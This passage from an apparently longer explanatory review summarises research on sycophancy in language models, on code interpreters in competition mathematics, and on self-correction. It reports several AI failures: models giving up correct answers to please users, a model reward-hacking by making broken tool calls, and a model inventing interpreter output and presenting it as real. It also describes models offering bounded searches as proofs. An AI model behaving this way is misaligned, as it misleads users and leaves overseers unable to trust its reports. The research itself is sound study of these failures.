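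Shapira and colleagues prove that training raises agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(s × reward) than correcting ones, where s is the strength of training. Under light training, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to raise it, even if most agreeing answers score poorly. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if that model almost never agrees with the mistake.

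The bias in the reward may come from raters who like supportive answers, or from raters who share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They did not test this, but thumbs-up ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt. A user who believes the answer is 3/10 is unlikely to reward a model for saying 3/5.

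They measured how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question that came with such a belief, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

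Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the last row of the table, it would be 0.28, which would bring agreement back to 20%. But the developer would need to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses.

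### How people rate agreement

Human raters favour agreement less consistently than this theory might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers, and measured how much more often they chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses paid crowdworkers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries. Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with true claims.

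For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live feedback, so this result lends some support to the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of them.

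The same study supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points. The profiles described invented people, so we can't tell from this figure how large the effect is in a real product.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate an assistant was with how much people liked it. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. On factual questions where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% correct, the one without special instructions with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic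 one with 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. For satisfaction it scored 3.76, against 4.41 for the ordinary model. A reward based on these ratings would have pushed the model away from its most reliable version. It might not have made the model much more sycophantic than the ordinary one, because neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

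### Giving up a correct answer

The pressure that leads a model to flatter users in a chat about policy can also undo sound mathematical reasoning. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. The model sees a student's correct solution and a message from the student saying it is wrong. Some models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The models differed more in how well they resisted the student than in how well they solved the problems, so a model's score on the problems did not fully predict whether it would defend correct work.

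*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports something similar for probability problems. The prompt presented a wrong answer as the user's own opinion and gave a reason for it. In one version, the reason was a faulty solution that a strong model had written. Every model configuration lost accuracy. How well a model solved the original problems was only weakly related to how well it resisted the wrong answer, and some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2, were very vulnerable to the model-written solutions.

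A model that never changed its answers would avoid these failures but would also keep all its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how pushback affects both right and wrong answers by responding to every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The effect on accuracy depends on three quantities: the share of questions the model first gets right (a), the share of right answers it then abandons (k), and the share of wrong answers it corrects (c).

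change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first answered 660 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly. Given up to 1,024 tokens to respond to the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147), which raised accuracy by 5.7 points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. The formula gives a break-even accuracy of c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers abandoned. For the longer replies, this is about 76%. If a model's initial accuracy is higher than that and the other two rates stay the same, the challenge lowers its accuracy.

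The questions were multiple choice and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models working on long proofs may behave differently. Still, the result shows that an approval reward doesn't account for whether the user's objection was right. A user who wrongly objects to a correct answer may be as pleased by a concession as one who has caught a real mistake, and training on their approval would then reward both concessions equally. Polite wording is also a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another small open model, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers.

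### Where sycophancy begins

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, which rewards the answers that people choose. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their three benchmarks asks questions about grade-school mathematics and medicine and then has another model argue against the answer, with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often, in per cent, each copy gave up a correct answer:

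| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The other two benchmarks measure agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the fine-tuned copy already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained copy. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

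The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages in some cases. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time by chance. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement from 84.8% to 92.0%. Counting only agreement above 50%, the fine-tuned copy had about 83% of the later level. In OLMo 3, the largest rise on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came during the training with verifiable rewards that followed preference training.

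Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to agreeing with users. Fine-tuning examples showed the pattern about as strongly as preference examples, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of the former. But other models had written much of the fine-tuning data, and some of them had already had preference training, which may be partly to blame for the sycophancy.

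Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect from preference training on one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged it with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points from DPO. Their rebuttals were more elaborate, and the fine-tuned model already gave in about 60% of the time, which may have left less room for an increase.

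Blank and colleagues found that OLMo gave way to users more often after preference training, though that training did not use user approval. In half of the main preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate of giving way to 35%, and swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in to a false objection, so a reviewer checking the data for flattery would have found nothing to remove.

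Some of the disagreement goes away if sycophancy is more than one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models defer to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", after pre-training alone. Dropping an answer because the user objects in the next message was mostly absent at that stage but appeared in every model after post-training. In the models where it could be checked, this behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

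Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked 741 saved copies of 30 models and usually found both behaviours before post-training. Their test differs in that they wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question for it, and a model may defend an answer less firmly when it did not produce that answer. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a contrary opinion more than doubled when instruction-style data entered the later part of pre-training. Post-training then moved the average amount of yielding up or down, typically by about 11 points, and largely determined which questions a model yielded on. Two models built on the same base can therefore yield by similar amounts on average but on different questions, so testing one is a poor way to predict where the other will fail.

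This evidence makes it unlikely that removing an approval reward would produce a model free of sycophancy, which fits the report that the restored GPT-4o was sycophantic too. OpenAI's thumbs signal may still have contributed, because these studies never tested a reward from live users. The preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came mostly from comparisons between models or from a model acting as judge. Even a modest weight on approval can bring back sycophancy that another reward was suppressing, whichever stage of training it came from. A developer could check for this by giving the same pressure test to models trained with and without the approval reward, using questions with known answers so that user approval does not affect the score.

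## Giving a model a code interpreter for competition mathematics

A user who objects to a correct answer may talk a model out of it. A code interpreter does not pressure the model this way, since it runs the model's program and returns the same output regardless of who is asking. That output gives the model new information from outside itself, but it is reliable only about what the program does.

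The model works in text until a calculation would help, then writes a short program. Software outside the model runs the program and adds its output, or an error message, to the text. The model reads this and continues, and it may write several more programs before it answers. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, describe each round in three steps:

1. program = model(problem, text so far)
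2. output = interpreter(program)
3. new text = text so far + program + output

Researchers call giving a model a code interpreter "tool-integrated reasoning." During training, Bai and colleagues exclude the interpreter's output from the loss, so the model learns only from the text it wrote.

The method began as a prompting technique. In late 2022, two groups introduced PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, in which a model writes its solution as a program and an interpreter computes the answer. ReAct, from the same year, let a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as a search, and Toolformer (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a tool. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to current practice. A model now usually learns from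 examples to alternate between reasoning and running code, then trains with verifiable rewards while a real interpreter runs its programs.

### A proof that tools add something

Yue and colleagues concluded that training with verifiable rewards makes a model more reliable but gives it no new kinds of reasoning. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that a tool removes this limit. Their argument relies on a model's support, the set of texts it has a nonzero probability of producing for a given problem. Earlier theoretical work had shown that training with verifiable rewards can't expand the support, because a correct solution that the model never samples never earns a reward.

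A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu set a threshold, ε, and count only texts whose probability is at least ε. They then prove that a tool can bring new solutions above the threshold:

1. Imagine a function H that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever the input repeats. Cryptographers call this a random oracle.
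2. Set a problem whose solution must contain H(x) for some given x.
3. A model with access to H calls it and copies the result into its solution.
4. The same model without access has to guess, and its chance of guessing all m bits is 2⁻ᵐ. If the whole solution has probability p with the tool, it has probability p × 2⁻ᵐ without it.
5. Choose an ε between these two numbers. The solution is now inside the support of the model with the tool and outside the support of the model without it.

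For example, with p = 0.5 and m = 20, the model without the tool succeeds about once in two million attempts, so a threshold of one in a thousand separates it from the model with the tool.

The proof also has to show that a model given the tool can still write every solution it could write before. Lin and Xu point out that the model can always choose not to call the tool. That keeps the probability of each of these solutions above zero, but the theorem needs it to stay above ε. A model that has learned to use the tool may write some of them so rarely that their probability falls below ε.

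They also argue that a program can be much shorter than the same computation written out in words. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the same search at ten tokens a check would take 100 million tokens. The models in their experiments could write at most 16,384 tokens, which is room for about 1,600 checks. For any token limit, some searches are too long to write out even though a program for them would fit.

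Neither argument settles how much a tool helps with ordinary mathematics. A random oracle has no pattern, so a model can learn its output only by calling it, whereas competition problems are designed to have fairly short solutions that people can find by hand in a few hours. The argument about length compares a program with the same search written out in words, but a model without a tool may find a different method. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to ten million takes ten million steps by brute force but one line with the formula n(n + 1)/2. A model with a tool also has to write the right program.

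### What happened on hard problems

To see how much a tool helps in practice, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to work with a Python interpreter. They compared it with Qwen3-8B reasoning in text alone on the AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The table gives pass@k in per cent:

| Samples per problem (k) | Omni-MATH, text | Omni-MATH, tool | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2025, tool |
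|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| 16 | 55.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 91.2 |
| 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 |

The model with the tool stayed ahead of the untrained model at every k, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments the untrained model caught up. At 256 samples, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems (about 79) went from unsolved to solved, and 1.8% (about 9) went from solved to unsolved. The AIME figures are less informative at 256 samples because a gap of ten percentage points is only three problems out of 30.

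The code interpreter's benefit seems to go beyond faster arithmetic. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. The tool helped most on the highest-rated problems, but it also raised pass@256 by about nine points on the most abstract ones.

One of the published solutions shows how a program can help after the main insight. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist with a and b different? The model reasoned in text that, if x = a/(a + b), the sides close up exactly when

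m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program subtracted π from the left side and looked for a change of sign between two values of x, which means a solution lies between them. It counted 940 pairs with a solution. The model had to derive the equation itself because the interpreter could not, but it could hardly have carried out the search in text.

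However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool, because the model with the tool had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text model in the pass@k tests was plain Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version, but they used it to compare accuracy during training. Some of the 15.4% may therefore come from reinforcement learning rather than the tool.

Bai and colleagues separated the effects of the interpreter and the training by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training, each time with and without code. Pass@k was much higher with code on all four benchmarks. At large k, the model scored highest with code and without the training, so in this experiment the interpreter, not the training, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

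Running the code matters more than writing it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers let a model solve one step of a task with a program, then switched execution off for the next step but left the program and its output in the conversation. The model could still reread the program and revise its answer up to three times, but this gave little of the benefit of execution.

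An interpreter helps less when the model has chosen the wrong approach. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorted a model's mistakes on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were common with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four. Bai and colleagues found only marginal gains in geometry, where success depends on setting up the right figure. In 36.0% of the 615 wrong answers to AIME problems they examined, every program had run without an error. A model can at least learn from a crash that something is wrong, and 39.4% of the correct answers included a program that had failed.

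### Why a bonus for early code backfires

Trained models often reason in text for a long time and call the interpreter only at the end. Lin and Xu suspected that earlier calls would let a model explore a problem with code, so they tried rewarding them. Each correct answer that used code received slightly more than 1 point if its first program came earlier than the group's average, and slightly less if it came later.

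This destabilised training because GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose that the model samples four answers to a problem and all four are correct. With invented positions and a small bonus, the calculation goes like this:

| First program at token | Bonus | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.126 | 1.126 | +1.26 |
| 2,000 | +0.063 | 1.063 | +0.63 |
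| 4,000 | −0.063 | 0.937 | −0.63 |
| 5,000 | −0.126 | 0.874 | −1.26 |

Subtracting the mean removes the 1 point that all four answers earned for being correct, so the advantages depend only on the timing bonus and would all be zero without it. Training then makes two correct solutions less likely because their code came late. Shrinking the bonus to a hundredth of its size wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would scale it back up and produce the same advantages.

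Lin and Xu's alternative, advantage shaping policy optimisation (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage after the division:

new advantage = advantage + d × (mean position − position) / mean length

The position is where the first program appears in an answer, the means cover the correct answers that used code, and d sets the strength of the adjustment. A cap keeps the adjustment below a fixed fraction of the original advantage. Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct, each with an advantage of +1.73. If their first programs appear at tokens 1,000 and 5,000, their mean length is 8,000 tokens and d is 2, the advantage rises to +2.23 for the answer with the earlier program and falls to +1.23 for the other. Both advantages remain positive, so training still favours both answers. When all the answers in a group are correct, the original advantage is zero, so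 the cap is also zero and timing has no effect.

With ASPO, the model wrote its first program around token 1,000 instead of token 4,000, and made 3.3 calls per AIME problem instead of 1.3. Rewards tied to tool use can go badly wrong, as Cursor found when its model learned to make broken calls, but Lin and Xu read many samples and saw no pointless code. Accuracy did not change measurably either. ASPO is therefore a safe way to make a model use code earlier and more often, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that earlier code leads to better solutions.

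### Teaching a model to use the tool without losing its other skills

Giving a model a tool can make it perform worse, even when it is free to ignore the tool. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models, as released, with access to a Python interpreter on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition-style problems.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool (%) | Accuracy, tool offered (%) | Calls per answer |
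|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost eight points while making essentially no calls to the code interpreter, so misleading output can't explain the drop. Merely offering the tool in the prompt seems to have been enough to disturb the model's reasoning. The ordinary instruct model lost even more, though Cheng and colleagues regard the problem as a weakness of thinking models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

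Their recipe, TRICE, starts with supervised fine-tuning on solutions by a larger model, the teacher. Two teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS wrote many short programs that each reused variables from the last, while MiniMax wrote long programs that each started afresh. A 4B model trained on GPT-OSS's solutions was more accurate than one trained on MiniMax's, and used 37,200 tokens per answer instead of 68,300. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small model can write short snippets more reliably. They also chose training problems on which the teacher did much better with the tool than without it. On problems from the 2025 HMMT, another American competition, the 4B model scored 75.0% after training on these problems and 69.6% after training on randomly chosen ones.

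Training on tool use alone made the 4B model much worse at solving problems without the interpreter. When Cheng and colleagues took the interpreter away, the model's accuracy on BeyondAIME was 34.1%, down from 54.3% before training, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. In one published example, the model wrote a Python program it could not run, made up the output and treated the invented numbers as evidence. It did this for several cases, then repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens. A reader unaware that the interpreter was off could have mistaken the invented output for a real result.

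Mixing ordinary text solutions into the training data restored text-only accuracy to 49.0%. Accuracy with the tool stayed about the same on BeyondAIME and rose on HMMT. Dropping solutions longer than 16,000 tokens raised the HMMT score further, from 78.3% to 82.5%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on 4,325 hard problems, each in a version with the tool and a version without. They rewarded only correct final answers. They gave no bonus for calling the tool because they feared reward hacking, and relied on problems hard enough to make it useful. The result depended on how long they had fine-tuned the model beforehand. After one pass through the fine-tuning data, the 30B model had learned to call the tool but not to benefit from it, and reinforcement learning later collapsed. It also collapsed for the model fine-tuned for 16 passes, even though that model started with a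 higher pass@1 than the one fine-tuned for eight, which trained well. Cheng and colleagues think the longer fine-tuning had led the model to copy quirks of its teacher.

| Model | Tool | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | APEX 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | no | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 2.8 |
| 4B after training | no | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 5.6 |
| 4B after training | yes | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
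| 30B before training | no | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| 30B after training | no | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 0.0 |
| 30B after training | yes | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 16.7 |

These scores allow a fairer estimate of what the tool adds than Lin and Xu's comparison, because they cover the same trained model with and without the interpreter. On BeyondAIME, the 30B model gained 5.1 points from training without the tool and another 11.5 from the interpreter, for a total of 16.6. On APEX, a small set of olympiad problems that most open models fail completely, the 30B model's whole gain came from the interpreter. But the 4B model lost 3.3 points on the AIME without the tool, so the remedy did not prevent every loss of skill.

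### Right answers with weaker arguments

All of these scores measure only whether the final answer is correct. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked at the reasoning behind such answers. They describe a failure they call tool-induced myopia, in which a model with an interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. The programs run correctly and the answer may be right, but the model uses a search or a numerical check in place of a mathematical argument.

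In one example, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a few cases by hand, then had a script try all 15 ways of forming pairs for starting numbers up to some limit. The script found the sets that start at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but a search with an upper limit can't rule out larger ones. A little algebra can. If the smallest number is n, the sum of two products exceeds the third by at least (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. That leaves only the starting numbers 1 to 6, which a program can check.

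The polygon solution has a similar gap. A change of sign between two test points proves that a solution exists, but a curve can also cross zero twice between them, and the test would miss both solutions. The curve in this problem bends only upwards, and with a little more work this shows that the polygon exists exactly when one of m and n is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The program's count was right, but the published working did not rule out a missed pair.

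A reward based on the final answer can't detect any of this, since "940" earns full marks whether the model proved it or only searched for it. If searching reaches the right number more often than proving does, training will favour searching. Scoring each step doesn't fully solve the problem, because every step the model wrote may be correct even if the proof is missing.

To measure the problem, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,000 of them, with and without each company's own interpreter. They then asked GPT-5 to compare the correct solutions, pick the better argument, and count how many steps of a reference solution each one left out.

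| Model | Accuracy, text → tool (%) | Judge preferred tool solution (%) | Missing steps, text → tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 |
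| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points while the written arguments became slightly worse. Step scores from a process reward model also fell for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 76.7% to 71.1% on average.

Most of the average rise in accuracy comes from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose tool solutions the judge preferred. The other five gained only 1.3 points on average. The evidence of worse reasoning is mixed for the two models that gained most. Their tool solutions left out more of the reference steps and had lower step scores, but the judge found fewer or milder errors in them.

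Another weakness is the reliance on GPT-5, which selected the problems, compared the arguments and counted the missing steps, and was also one of the seven models under test. Two researchers checked its selection on 40 problems. Where GPT-5 had labelled Python useful but not sufficient, both agreed with the label 76.2% of the time. The count of missing steps also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference, as solutions that use a program often do. Finally, the interpreter let models solve more problems, and some of the additional ones may be harder, which would make a complete argument less likely.

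Some of the other evidence does not depend on GPT-5 alone. The researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as most at risk and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the failure exists, but it is weak evidence of how common the failure is, since they chose the worst cases. They also found that the text solution won more often as the number of tool calls rose. Harder problems may cause both, but the finding is a reason for caution about training that encourages more calls, as ASPO does, and then checks only accuracy.

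Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two fixes on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge, GPT-5, then preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second fix used DPO on pairs of solutions that reached the same results and differed only in their reasoning. The preferred solution came from the new prompt, and the rejected one was the same solution after the model had rewritten part of it to rely on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%. But the step-level score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so the evidence of improvement is largely GPT-5's judgement.

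Models can also rely too little on the interpreter. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models on four sets of hard problems. In every combination, at least 15% of errors occurred because the model ignored the interpreter's correct output and followed its own reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen model that used Python mainly to confirm what it had already worked out.

For someone supervising a model, a program has a clear advantage over text because anyone can rerun it to check whether the output is real. Checking whether the program answers the question is much harder. A proof assistant solves this problem by checking every step of a formal proof, but only if the model can write the whole argument in the proof assistant's language.

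### Search, and scores at the frontier

Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to web search. Without search, a model would have to guess the contents of a page it has never seen, much as it would have to guess the output of a random oracle. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) provides some experimental support. On tasks that require gathering information in several dependent steps, reinforcement learning with tools raised pass@k above the original model's, and the gap widened as k grew. On simpler tasks the two models' pass@k converged, as Yue and colleagues had found for text. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the model able to solve fewer of the multi-step tasks, so the benefit came from the model's own exploration during reinforcement learning.

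Search results are less reliable than an interpreter's output because a web page can be wrong. *ReVision* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-397B with and without search, page visits and Python on 11,572 questions about images. The tools raised accuracy on all six benchmarks but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how this can happen. In one case, a model had memorized the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a different one, and a program then used the wrong value in an otherwise correct calculation. In other cases, the search found nothing, and the model did not give an answer that it could have recalled.

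Search also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a model may find the answers online. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on the benchmark of the same name, gives 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with search and code execution. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model look for answers that came from such sources and mark them wrong. The 7.9-point gain comes from search and code execution together, so it does not show how much either contributed.

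Frontier models' mathematics scores have risen too fast for tools alone to explain. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than that. All three ran on the same standard setup, so the differences in their scores reflect the models.

The largest recent gain from tools is on visual puzzles. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Fable 5 solved 50.6% of 85 puzzles when it could write and run code, while the best model without tools solved 10.6%. Code helped most when the model could measure something instead of judging it by eye, for instance by cropping an image and comparing brightness. Every model with code scored zero on puzzles that required counting the loops in a tangle.

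*DecoyCount* (2026) compares how much models gain from a tool with how much they gain from knowing what to do. The models count things in pictures that contain a trap. GPT-6 scored 27.3% without help, 35.7% with a code interpreter, 46.7% with a hint that identified the trap, and 57.7% with both. The hint helped more than the interpreter because the model could already count reasonably well once it knew what to count.

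## Asking a model to find its own mistakes

Rereading its own answer usually doesn't give a model new information the way a hint or the output of a program does, so any correction has to come from the same weights that produced the mistake. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether that can work.

### Early gains and what lay behind them

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The prompts included examples of comments that identified a particular fault and suggested a fix. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. In a dialogue task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its original ones 74.6% of the time.

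Mathematics was the exception. On grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 did not improve, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 each improved by 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, because the model could correct some mistakes that it had not found itself.

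In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave a model several attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a short note about what had gone wrong, and the next prompt included up to three of these notes. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. The method also raised the best result on the HumanEval programming problems to 91%, from GPT-4's 80%. But the agents also got feedback from their environment, since the game responded to each action and the programs were run against tests. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a grader told the model whether each answer was correct, without revealing the right one.

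Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much that knowledge was worth. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

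| Model and test | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Using the answer key prevents any right answer from being changed, and it can make guessing look like correction. CommonSenseQA offers five choices per question, so a model that picked at random from the choices it had not yet tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, only 1.8 points below its actual score.

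Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the largest gains in *Self-Refine*. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and review had raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. This gain came about because the first prompt had not clearly asked for all the concepts. When the researchers added that request, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and review then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

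These results concern reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that models can judge some other qualities of an answer, such as whether it is inappropriate. This helps explain why asking a model to critique an answer against written principles can work even when asking it to find logical errors does not.

### The condition for a gain

The effect of review on accuracy follows the same arithmetic that Lee used for a user's "Are you sure?" Suppose that a model first gets a share *a* of its answers right. Review then breaks a right answer with probability *b* and fixes a wrong one with probability *c*. It gains *c*(1 − *a*) of all the answers and loses *ab*, so it helps only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *ab*. Dividing both sides by *b*(1 − *a*) gives:

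c / b > a / (1 − a)

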